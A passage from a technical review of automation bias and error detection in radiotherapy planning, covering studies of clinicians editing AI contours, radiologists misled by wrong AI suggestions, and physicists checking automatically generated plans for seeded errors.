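Both oncologists produced less accurate contours when they edited the software's contour than when they drew their own. Judged by overlap, editing closed about two-thirds of the gap between the software's contour and the ones they drew themselves. Editing also made the oncologists agree more with each other, raising the overlap between their contours from 0.78 to 0.89 in the 15 patients used for that comparison. A clinic that measured only agreement would conclude that its contours had improved, even though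 both oncologists had moved towards the software's less accurate contour.

This is better evidence than the bladder study that the software's contours influence the people editing them, though it comes from only two oncologists. They always drew the manual contours first, so something else could have changed before they edited the software's. If they were also the two prostate oncologists on the reference panel, the reference would tend to resemble their manual work. Staying too close to the software also cannot explain why the second oncologist's edits increased the edge distance from the reference.

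Arjmandi and colleagues offer another explanation, that the oncologists may have decided the contours were good enough and more editing was not worth the time, which would be a clinical judgement rather than a bias. Light editing was reasonable for the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, where the software was already accurate, and the results were mostly as good as manual contours or better.

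The prostate contours were good enough if a plan based on them would have treated the whole prostate, but the dose calculations do not settle whether it would have. The researchers measured the dose that a plan made for the reference contours delivered to the other contours. On average, this plan covered the edited contours better than the manual ones, partly because the edited contours were too small in the middle of the prostate and so lay inside the high-dose region. The researchers also made a new plan for each set of contours. All of these plans met the clinic's limits, apparently as measured on the contours used to make them. A plan made for a contour that was too small could meet those limits and still underdose part of the real prostate.

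Clinicians don't accept everything the software draws. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026), reviewers said that 84% of 396 sets of AI-drawn organ contours needed editing, though most of those needed only minor edits. But the physicians in the bladder study also edited most of what they saw, and we can't tell from a count of edits whether the edits went far enough.

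### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Experiments on reading medical images provide more direct evidence, because researchers controlled when the software was wrong. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

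Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but there were only five of them. Less experienced readers' accuracy fell much further when the suggestion was wrong, to about 20%.

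These falls probably overstate the harm. The radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If experienced readers had graded 65% correctly on their own, to take an invented figure, the right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 17 points and the wrong ones would have lowered it by about 20. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

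Two later experiments also had readers work without software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, once with commercial software and once without. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm. The researchers counted how often readers were certain that the marked vessel was normal.

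In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite error. Ten British breast screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms without software, then again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. In 14 of the cases, the software had missed a cancer.

| Experiment | Readers | Correct, for comparison | Correct when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
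| Dratsch and colleagues: grading mammograms | 11 inexperienced | 79.7% (right suggestion) | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% (right suggestion) | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 5 very experienced | 82.3% (right suggestion) | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: certain that a normal vessel was normal | 3 inexperienced | 19 of 30 (no software) | 7 of 30 |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (no software) | 14 of 30 |
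| Kim and colleagues | 3 very experienced | 19 of 30 (no software) | 19 of 30 |
| Taib and colleagues: finding cancers that the software missed | 10, with a median of 14 years' experience | 71% (no software) | 39% |

The eye-tracking results help distinguish deference from inattention. For cancers that the software missed, readers' eyes settled on the image 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6%, while their detection rate fell by nearly half. Readers seem to have looked at the images about as actively with the software as without it, but been readier to decide that nothing was wrong. They may also have looked less at the cancer itself, which an average over the whole image would not show.

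The same readers did not always follow the software. When it marked normal mammograms as suspicious, they correctly dismissed 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one example in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the software and two did with it.

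The readers raised fewer false alarms and missed more cancers in the second round, as would be expected if they had become less willing to call anything suspicious. They may also have taken the software's scores as reassurance. In AuntMinnie's example, the marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, so a reader who dismissed them could still have been following the software. In either case, the fall from 71% to 39% cannot be attributed entirely to readers believing the software about a particular image.

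Two readers in the aneurysm experiment told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up anything the software marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. The software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

### How much experience helps

Experience reduced deference in most of these experiments but did not reliably prevent it. The very experienced aneurysm readers were no less certain about normal vessels when the software had marked them, but there were only three of them. The task may also have suited them, because the software's false findings were things like a loop in a vessel, which a specialist can recognise by looking at the marked spot. Grading a mammogram leaves more room for doubt, and the most experienced mammogram readers were often misled. Taib and colleagues'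 screening readers, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience, were often misled too.

In the bladder study, physicians with more than four years of contouring experience left about 12 percentage points less of the error uncorrected than those with under two years. Those with two to four years did as well as the most experienced. The best and worst individuals differed by about 60 points, so years of experience would be a poor guide to which physician should review the software's contours.

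### From suggested answers to finished plans

All three groups of radiologists received a suggested answer to a question they could have answered from the image alone. A physicist receives a finished plan and has a duty to find faults in it, which might make her more sceptical. But she can accept an error by saying nothing, whereas a radiologist has to grade every mammogram. She is most like the readers whose software had missed a cancer, because they also had no warning to prompt a second look.

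How far the image-reading findings apply to plan checking probably depends on what the checker is reviewing. A checker needs little confidence to object to a dose that differs from the prescription. Reviewing a contour is more like reading a mammogram, because the reviewer has to judge an uncertain boundary while looking at someone else's answer. The image-reading experiments are a better guide to physicians reviewing contours than to physicists comparing numbers. Physicists' reluctance to question contours at all, which came up in the hazard tests, would add to the problem.

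Time pressure may matter too. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. The experts relied on the AI more when working against a timer. They were also more likely to follow a wrong AI estimate if it resembled their own earlier mistake, which is confirmation bias rather than automation bias. Similarly, a physicist who expects a 5 mm margin may accept one without checking the physician's request for 7 mm, whether a person or software applied the margin.

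The biggest obstacle to applying this research is that checkers also receive manual plans already finished. If physicists defer to any finished plan, they will miss errors in both kinds, and automation will make no difference to their detection rate. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with chest X-rays in *Do as AI say*. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight cases each, with written diagnostic advice that was wrong in two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told randomly chosen participants that it came from an AI system and told the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

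Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they were misled about as much. The labels could still differ moderately in their effect, because each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice. But the result is evidence against assuming that people who follow wrong advice from software would have caught the same mistake from a colleague.

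Stated opinions of AI are also an unreliable guide to how many errors checkers miss, so a survey of how much physicists trust planning software would reveal little. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians rated advice higher when it was labeled as coming from AI, but all the advice was correct.

### Testing trust in plan review

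Nobody appears to have run Gaube and colleagues' experiment with treatment plans. Physicists would check the same plans with the same seeded errors, each plan labeled "automatic" or "manual" at random. Any difference in detection rate between the two labels would then come from what the physicists believed about how a plan was made.

The physicists would have to believe the labels. Those who know the RPA might recognise its style, so the researchers would need a treatment for which manual and automatic plans look alike, as they do with the total body irradiation software described earlier. They would also need plenty of correct plans, because physicists who distrust software might flag more of the plans labelled automatic, whether or not those plans contain errors.

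Deference is harder to score in plan checking than in image reading. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's specific mistake. That rule does not work for plans, because every missed error matches the software's mistake, no matter why the checker missed it. Logging which windows each physicist opened and what she measured would help identify errors she never looked for. It would also be worth asking her afterwards why she passed the errors she did look at. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents said they changed their grades sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves.

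The experiment would have to be much larger than any so far. If physicists catch 67% of errors in plans labelled manual, as they did in the mock charts, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57% under the other label would require about 370 reviews of faulty plans per label, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Detecting a fall to 47% would require about 90. The RPA checklist experiment had 40 in each round. The experiment would also need many physicists, because attitudes to software vary so much. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, two oncologists almost never preferred the AI plan and two often did.

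Trust also takes time to build. Dratsch et al. and Kim et al. both began by showing readers correct results, but a few correct examples don't build as much trust as a year of good plans. Physicists who already review both automated and manual plans every week would be the most informative participants.

A similar experiment on contour review could separate trust in the software from anchoring on the starting contour. Physicians would correct identical faulty contours, randomly labelled as drawn by software or by a colleague, and would draw contours for other cases from scratch. If they left the same share of the error uncorrected under both labels but were more accurate from scratch, the problem would be anchoring rather than trust.

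## Whether the errors left in automatic plans are harder to see

Even a careful physicist who trusts no software can miss an error if nothing in the plan looks wrong. On this view, detection depends on the kind of error, regardless of whether a person or software made the plan, and automation matters because it changes which errors remain. Software prevents many copying errors, but people still type in the prescription, targets and margins. If mistakes in those entries are harder to notice than the errors software prevents, checkers will catch a smaller share of errors even if they work exactly as before.

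Checkers catch some kinds of error in manual plans far more often than others. Physicists reviewing the mock charts caught nearly every dose mismatch but none of the wrong scans. In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022) found that the physics check at Northwell Health had caught 14 of 16 reported errors about which side of the body to treat, but only 10 of 32 involving incorrect beam settings.

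### How a wrong entry produces a consistent plan

Suppose the physician treating the man with prostate cancer wants a margin of 4 mm at the back of the prostate, next to the rectum, and 6 mm everywhere else, but the person filling in the service request types 3 mm. The RPA draws the prostate correctly, adds 3 mm all round and uses the result as the PTV. It then adjusts the beams until this PTV receives the intended dose.

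When the physicist opens the plan, the beams match the shape of the PTV and the PTV meets its dose goals, because the planning system measures the dose on the same undersized PTV that the software planned for. The organ doses may look better than usual, since a smaller PTV overlaps less with the rectum and bladder. To find the error, she has to notice that the gap between the PTV and the target outlined inside it is too narrow.

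Court and colleagues created four plans with this error for their 2026 experiment. They measured the dose to both the PTV used for planning and the PTV specified in the written planning directive. The table gives the median D98%, the dose that at least 98% of the target receives.

| Target | Goal for D98% | Measured on the PTV used for planning | Measured on the correct PTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
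| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

All three targets met their dose goals on the PTV used for planning but not on the correct PTV. The prostate fell short by 0.8 Gy and the lymph nodes by nearly 3 Gy, although only two of the four plans treated the nodes. Most of the shortfall is probably in the outer rim of the PTV, so the prostate might still get its full dose if it stayed exactly where it was on the planning scan, but the margin is meant to cover days when it moves.

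A wrong prescription also produces a consistent plan. If somebody enters 66 Gy instead of 60, the software plans for 66 Gy and meets the goals for that dose. But the dose appears in the plan as a number, and the RPA includes it in the PTV's name, so a physicist who knows that the directive specifies 60 Gy only has to compare the two. The margin normally appears only as a distance between contours. If physicists catch wrong prescriptions much more reliably than wrong margins, consistency alone cannot explain why they miss errors.

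### Twenty plans and five physicists

Court and colleagues made 20 prostate plans with a prototype of the RPA that is not yet in clinical use. Ten scans came from typical patients at their clinic and ten from a public collection of unusual anatomy, which gave reviewers other problems to find. The researchers deliberately put errors in five of the plans: a 3 mm margin in three, a 66 Gy prescription in one, and both in another.

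Five physicists from one institution, with three months to ten years of clinical experience, reviewed the plans in RayStation, a commercial planning system. They had the planning directive, which listed the standard prescriptions, dose limits and margins, but not the service request. The researchers told the physicists that people had typed in the plan details and asked them to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan. They did not mention wrong margins or provide a checklist, because they wanted the physicists to review the plans as they usually would.

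In phase 1, the physicists reviewed ten plans in which the PTVs had their usual names. In phase 2, they reviewed the other ten, with "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" added to each PTV's name. After seeing the results, the researchers added phase 3, in which the physicists reviewed the first ten plans again with an extra outline on the scan for comparison.

Four of the five physicists caught the wrong prescription in phase 1, and three of the five did so in phase 2. Court and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 80%, but it is unclear how they calculated it. They list one wrong prescription in phase 2 in their table of plans, which would make the total 7 of 10, or 70%, but they say in the text that there were two. If three physicists caught both and the other two caught neither, the total would be 10 of 15, or 67%. The rate would reach 80% only if the other two each caught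 one, which Court and colleagues do not mention.

A detection rate of about 70% is close to the 67% average from the mock charts, which weakens the researchers' claim that it was higher than studies of physics review generally report. The absence of false alarms is more impressive. If the table is right, the physicists reviewed correct prescriptions 90 times in the first two phases and never flagged one.

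### What a 60% detection rate hides

Results for the margins were very different. In phases 1 and 2, three physicists flagged all four wrong margins, and the other two never commented on margins. The table below covers those two phases, in which 16 of the 20 plans had correct margins. The numbers of false alarms follow from the published specificities, and the letters are only for reference.

| Physicist | Wrong margins flagged | Correct margins flagged (false alarms) | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
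|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 100% | No flags |
| E | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 100% | No flags |
| All five | 12 of 20 (60%) | 31 of 80 (39%) | 61% | 12 of 43 (28%) |

The pooled detection rate is 60%, not far below the 67% from the mock charts. But the physicists also flagged 39% of the correct margins. They made 43 flags in 100 reviews, so flags placed at random would have caught about 43% of the errors.

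Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans. The chance that 18 plans picked at random include all four wrong ones is (18 × 17 × 16 × 15) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17), or 63%, so A's perfect detection rate is little evidence that A can recognise a wrong margin. The same calculation gives 28% for B, who flagged 15 plans, and 4% for C, who flagged 10, so only C's result is hard to attribute to luck.

The 60% is also an average over five physicists, three of whom caught every wrong margin and two of whom caught none. Because detection depended entirely on the reviewer, the sample is effectively five physicists, not 20 opportunities to catch an error. Three out of five is consistent with anywhere from about 23% to 88% of physicists checking margins.

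In a clinic, wrong margins are presumably much rarer than one plan in five. If 1 plan in 100 had one, C would flag it along with about 37 correct plans, and A would flag it along with about 87. Each false alarm might take only a minute or two to check, because the physicist could read the margin typed in the service request. But if she has to do that for most of her plans, she might as well read the request every time and skip the measuring.

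### Why margins are hard to measure

Two of the three physicists who checked margins used the planning system's measuring tool. They told Court and colleagues that this was difficult because margins are three-dimensional and some structures are small. A measurement on a single slice of the scan is too large wherever the surface is not perpendicular to that slice, such as near the top and bottom of the prostate.

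If a prostate were a sphere with a radius of 25 mm, a true margin of 3 mm would measure 4.6 mm on a slice 20 mm above its centre, and a true margin of 6 mm would measure 8.7 mm. A physicist measuring on that slice could easily accept a wrong margin or object to a correct one. At the back of the prostate, the wrong margin in the experiment differed from the correct one by only 1 mm.

The third physicist recreated the expansion in RayStation and compared it with the RPA's version. This should be more reliable than using a ruler, but the RPA makes its expansions in a different planning system, Eclipse, and two systems can draw slightly different outlines from the same contour and margin. Court and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to expect agreement to within 1 mm, so a reviewer who expects an exact match will object to correct margins.

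### Why the labels and reference outlines failed

For phase 3, the researchers used RayStation to add an outline 5 mm outside each CTV as a visual guide, but the reviewers' specificity did not improve. The 5 mm margin may have been part of the problem, because it matched the directive only for the lymph nodes. Around most of the prostate, a correct PTV would lie 1 mm outside the guide and a wrong one 2 mm inside it. At the back, both would lie inside it, the correct one by 1 mm and the wrong one by 2 mm. An outline drawn with the directive's own margins would have been a fairer test of whether a guide helps.

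In phase 2, reviewers could have sorted all ten plans correctly by relying on the margin labels in the PTV names. But D and E still missed both wrong margins, and the other three raised 13 false alarms on plans whose PTV names included "StandardMargin". Court and colleagues think the reviewers may not have expected to find margin information there. The researchers chose not to point out the labels because that would have revealed what they were testing, and because many users never read the documentation anyway.

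The three physicists who checked margins raised fewer false alarms with the labels, 13 in 24 reviews of correct plans compared with 18 in 24 before. Either chance or the change of patients could explain the difference.

In other circumstances, a structure's name can reveal a wrong expansion. In *RO-ILS Case Study 09*, an incident published by the American Society for Radiation Oncology, a radiation oncologist meant to expand the visible tumour by 20 mm to form the CTV but expanded it by only 7 mm, then approved the resulting plan. The clinic had put the intended expansion in the CTV's name, and a physics check caught the error because the contour did not match the name.

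That error was 13 mm, much larger than the one in the experiment, which was at most 3 mm. The name also recorded the physician's intention separately from the contour, which gave the checker two things to compare. If the RPA wrote "3mm" in the name of a PTV, the name and the contour would always agree, because both would come from the same typed entry. "NonStandardMargin" avoids this by comparing the entry with the clinic's standard, but it can't distinguish a typing mistake from a margin the physician deliberately changed.

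### Defaults, alerts and other remedies

In a focus group after the experiment, the participants proposed six remedies. In rough order of likely effectiveness, they were default margins for each institution, alerts on the service request, a checklist of high-risk items, software that verifies margins, more realistic expectations during training, and warnings in the user guide. Court and colleagues stress that the ranking comes from discussion and that the proposals still need testing.

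The RPA team is already adding the first two. Default margins should make wrong entries rarer, because most users would not need to type a margin. But the remaining errors might be harder to catch. If a patient needs an unusual margin and nobody changes the default, the plan will look like every other plan.

When a user changed a margin, the alerts would warn that reviewers are unlikely to catch a mistake. They would appear while the form was still open, when a correction takes almost no effort. They would not appear when a user wrongly left the default in place, and users who often change margins for good reasons might learn to dismiss the alerts.

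A checklist might have prompted D and E to look at the margins, and Nealon and colleagues found that a checklist helped physicists catch other errors in RPA plans. But it would not have made A's measurements more accurate. Clinics would need verification software for that, and such software already exists. *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program at the University of Maryland that checks the expansion from CTV to PTV, along with dozens of other items. The paper's estimate of the program's benefits assumes that the errors left for people to find fall in proportion to the number of checks the software takes over, so it doesn't show how many wrong margins the program would catch.

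Any such program would also have to take the intended margin from the clinic's protocol or the physician's own instructions. If it took the margin from the service request, it would compare the 3 mm somebody entered with the 3 mm the software applied, and pass the plan. ASTRO's *2024 dosimetry great catch* (2024) recommends software that warns when targets are not in the expected order of size, with the PTV larger than the CTV. That would catch some gross mistakes, but not this one, because a PTV with a 3 mm margin is still larger than its CTV.

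### Whether automation made the margins harder to check

Court and colleagues conclude that clinics can't rely on physics review to catch wrong margins in tools like the RPA. The experiment was small and covered only prostate plans, but they argue that more testing is unlikely to change a negative result. Their warning to clinics seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that automation caused the physicists to miss the errors, because nobody gave them manual plans with the same wrong margins.

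Checkers would probably have struggled to catch wrong margins in manual plans too. Task Group 275, which considered margins hard to review in ordinary practice, placed improper PTV margins among its ten riskiest failure modes. ASTRO's case study describes wrong expansions as particularly difficult to detect because margins often depend on clinical judgement and clinics may not document them. In a manual workflow, a planner types the margin into the planning system and can mistype it just as easily. The planner's checklist in the guideline by Xia and colleagues has an item on whether the PTV is "logical", without stray fragments, but none on whether the margin is right.

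Automation may still make margins harder to check in some clinics. In many manual workflows, the planner and the physicist use the same planning system, so a physicist who repeats the margin expansion should get the same outline. With the RPA, the physicist may be comparing outlines from two different systems, and this mismatch caused false alarms in the experiment. A comparison group of manual plans made in RayStation would have shown how many of the 31 false alarms it caused. If it caused most of them, a planning tool built into the clinic's own system would avoid the problem.

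A fully automatic workflow may also remove the step where some clinics catch wrong margins. Riegel and colleagues report that the ten physicists who examined Northwell Health's checks relied on its daily pre-planning contour reviews to catch improper PTV margins. The RPA prototype draws the contours and computes the plan in one run, so a clinic would have to check the margins either on the service request beforehand or after the plan was finished.

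Physicists may also check margins less often when software applies them. Cancer Care Ontario's *Current Practices of Medical Physics External Beam Plan Checking* reports a survey of 15 cancer centres, which asked whether physicists still checked margins applied by a script, a small program that uses preset values. The question applied to eight centres. All the physicists still checked at three of them, most did at two, and only some did at the other three. Skipping the check may be reasonable if the script always applies the same tested margin. It would be riskier with the RPA prototype, where somebody types in the margin for each patient.

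## Whether detection rates can be compared across workflows

No published study appears to have tested the same physicists on the same errors in both automatic and manual plans. Comparing the two workflows therefore requires detection rates from separate studies, and the result depends on which studies are chosen.

| Study | Plans | Errors | Errors per plan | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
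| Nealon and colleagues, physicists without a checklist | Automatic | Seeded, 5 types | 0.5 | Errors found | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Mock charts | Manual | Seeded, 17 errors | 2.8 | Errors found | 67% of 113 |
| Near-miss log | Manual | Real, logged by staff | Unknown | Logged errors found | 47 of 125 (38%) |
| 2012 incident study | Manual | Real, reported by staff | Unknown | Incidents that plan review could have caught | 63% |

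Comparing the 68% with the mock charts suggests that automation makes no difference, while comparing it with the near-miss log suggests that automatic plans are far easier to check. The 60% that Court and colleagues found for wrong margins could be used to argue that automation makes checking slightly harder. The 63% from 2012 does not belong in the comparison because it is not a detection rate. The best available pair is 68% and 67%, since both come from seeded errors, but even these are hard to compare.

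### How precise 27 out of 40 is

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The detection rate for automatic plans was 67.5% (n = 40), with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 80%. The interval for the manual plans in the mock charts is narrower, at 58% to 75%. Given both intervals, the detection rate for automatic plans could be between about 17 percentage points lower and 16 points higher than for manual plans. Although the observed rates are nearly identical, the true difference could therefore be large enough to matter to patients.

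The calculation also assumes 40 independent attempts, but eight physicists made five attempts each. Because a careful physicist will tend to find more errors than a hurried one, giving another error to the same physicist adds less information than giving it to a new one. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, adjusts for this, where m is the number of errors per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The 40 attempts would then be equivalent to about 29 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 49% and 82%.

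Nealon and colleagues' results suggest some clustering. The number of errors each physicist found had a standard deviation of 1.1. If all eight physicists had been equally good, chance would have produced about 0.9, given how much easier some errors were than others. Eight people are too few to measure the correlation well, but using their eight scores as the data avoids having to guess it, and gives an interval of 49% to 86%. The clustering was complete in Court and colleagues' experiment, where each physicist caught either every wrong margin or none in the first two phases.

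These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which physicists happened to take part. Nealon and colleagues also chose which five errors to plant, and five different errors could have produced a very different detection rate.

### Which errors the researchers planted

When errors are seeded, the total number is known, but the detection rate depends on which errors are chosen. Nealon and colleagues chose errors for the automatic plans from the high-risk failures in their FMEA. Failures score higher in an FMEA when experts think they are hard to notice, so difficult errors were more likely to be chosen. The errors in the mock charts came from incident reports, so each kind had been noticed at least once in practice. The automatic plans may therefore have been the harder test, and their detection rate might have been above 67% with a fairer choice of errors.

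Natural errors also differ from those that researchers plant in finished plans. In a manual workflow, the planner has probably fixed the mistakes she noticed before the plan reaches the physicist, whereas planted errors haven't gone through that step. This could be one reason physicists caught 67% of errors in the mock charts but only 38% of the near misses they could have detected, though unreported catches could also explain the gap.

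Changing a single error can change these rates considerably. Without the checklist, the physicists in Nealon and colleagues' study found only 2 of 8 dose normalisation errors, but 21 of 24 errors of the three easiest types. With another easy error in place of the normalisation error, they would probably have found about 32 of 40, or 80%. Leaving the wrong-CT-scan error out of the mock charts would have raised the detection rate from 67% to 71%.

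Real errors pose the same problem, because automation tends to prevent the ones that are easy to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists catch 90% of dose mismatches and 30% of wrong margins in both manual and automated plans. If software prevents most of the mismatches but none of the wrong margins, physicists will catch a smaller share of all errors in automated plans, even though they are just as good at catching each type.

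| | Manual plans | Automatic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Dose mismatches found | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Wrong margins found | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All errors found | 78 of 100 (78%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Errors missed | 22 | 16 |

The pooled detection rate falls by 18 points even though the physicists are equally good at finding each type of error. It would have fallen even if they had improved at finding both types. If they had found 19 of the 20 mismatches and 7 of the 20 wrong margins in the automatic plans, the pooled rate would have been 65%, still well below 78%.

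Comparing the workflows one type of error at a time, or applying each workflow's detection rates to the same mix of errors, would avoid this problem. In the table, both workflows would have an overall detection rate of 60% if each had equal numbers of mismatches and wrong margins. The existing experiments don't allow either comparison, because none of the mock-chart errors with published detection rates exactly matches an error in Nealon and colleagues' test.

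### When errors are rare

Errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the mock charts or in Nealon and colleagues' test, where half the plans were faulty. The physicist in Kiel recorded about 4 serious errors per 100 plans, but he may have missed others.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the first experiment on it, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches of mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and baggage scans. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

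Researchers have more than one explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combine earlier experiments to study shifts in people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they want before they report a target. Somebody who rarely sees a target may come to want more evidence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses to lapses of attention, after comparing 60 people's searches for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. In plan review, a physicist with a stricter criterion should miss more errors but also raise fewer false alarms, whereas one whose mind wanders would miss errors without raising fewer false alarms.

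The low-prevalence effect is some reason to think that checkers catch a smaller share of errors in automatically generated plans, whether or not they trust the software. If automatic planning cut the share of faulty plans from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, physicists might miss a larger share of the remaining errors simply because they were rare. A clinic with exceptionally careful human planners would have the same problem.

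Rarity may also affect each type of error separately. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people looking for several kinds of target at once did better on the kinds that appeared more often. A physicist who sees a wrong field label every week and a wrong scan once in several years might therefore be especially likely to miss the wrong scan. Automation could change the detection rate for a type of error by changing how common it is, so the fixed rates of 90% and 30% in the invented example are a simplification.

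The size of the effect can't be applied directly to plan review, because most of these experiments asked people to find something in an image. A physicist spends much of her time on a list of specific comparisons. If she compares the planned dose with the prescribed dose, she will probably notice a mismatch, even if mismatches are rare. The danger is that she stops making the comparison. The effect seems more likely to carry over to contours, which she or a physician has to search by eye.

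Even so, the experiments give good reason to expect that both 67% and 68% are too high for routine work. They also bear on the Yale researchers' proposal that chart rounds routinely include plans with planted errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including pairing them up and making them respond more slowly. The only one that worked was to include short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

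### What reviewers knew and what they flagged

Reviewers' preparation also differed between studies. The physicists in the checklist study had training videos about the RPA's errors, worked at the hospital that develops it and were already familiar with it. Court and colleagues, and Nealon and colleagues in their hazard tests, did not tell reviewers what they were testing. A difference in detection rates between any of these experiments could come from how the reviewers were briefed.

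Training and familiarity probably raised the 68% detection rate, but physicists checking manual plans benefit from years of practice. We can't work out the net effect of these advantages on the comparison. A hospital considering automatic planning would most like to know how well its own physicists would detect errors after six months with the software, but neither experiment tested that.

Nealon and colleagues did not count false alarms, which is a more serious gap. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a physicist can tell faulty plans from correct ones and how willing she is to flag a plan. It measures the ability as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between how suspicious faulty and correct plans look to her. In the simplest version, d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve.

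Two physicists who are equally good at recognising an error can have detection rates that differ by 34 points. In a hypothetical example, both have a d′ of 1.5. One flags anything mildly suspicious, catching 84% of errors but also flagging 31% of correct plans. The other flags a plan only when she is fairly sure it contains an error, catching 50% of errors and flagging 7% of correct plans.

The detection rate of 27 out of 40 could reflect very different levels of ability, depending on how often the physicists also flagged correct plans. If Nealon and colleagues' physicists flagged 5% of correct plans, their d′, which measures how well they told flawed plans from correct ones, was about 2.1. If they flagged 40%, it was only about 0.7. If physicists who distrust software flag its plans more readily, comparing detection rates alone would make automatic plans look easier to check than they are.

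### Errors found and errors that reach patients

If physics plan review is the only check, then

errors reaching patients = errors made × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a clinic's manual plans contain 10 errors per 100 plans and physicists catch 67% of them, so 3.3 get through. If automatic planning halves the errors to 5 per 100 plans but physicists catch only 50%, 2.5 get through. Patients are still better off, even though the detection rate has dropped by 17 percentage points. The rate would have to drop to 34% before as many errors got through as with manual planning.

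A clinic that bought the software because of this calculation would be relying on its estimate of how many errors are made, which is usually the less reliable number. The developers can show that software prevents some copying errors, but nobody has counted all the errors that remain in ordinary automatic plans and in comparable manual ones.

The formula also counts every error equally. If one of the 3.3 errors in the manual plans and two of the 2.5 in the automatic plans could seriously harm a patient, automation would have made treatment more dangerous despite reducing the number of errors. A single wrong default can also affect many patients.

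Estimating how many errors reach patients also requires multiplying the result by the share of errors that each later check misses. For example, therapists take images of the patient before treatment, and might catch 80% of the misplaced isocentres that physicists overlook. If physicists missed 3 such errors, an average of 0.6 would reach patients. The same images would probably not reveal a PTV margin that was 3 mm too small, since the patient would be in the planned position. If automation makes margin errors a larger share of the total, a larger share of the errors that physicists miss could reach patients.

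### What incident reports can show

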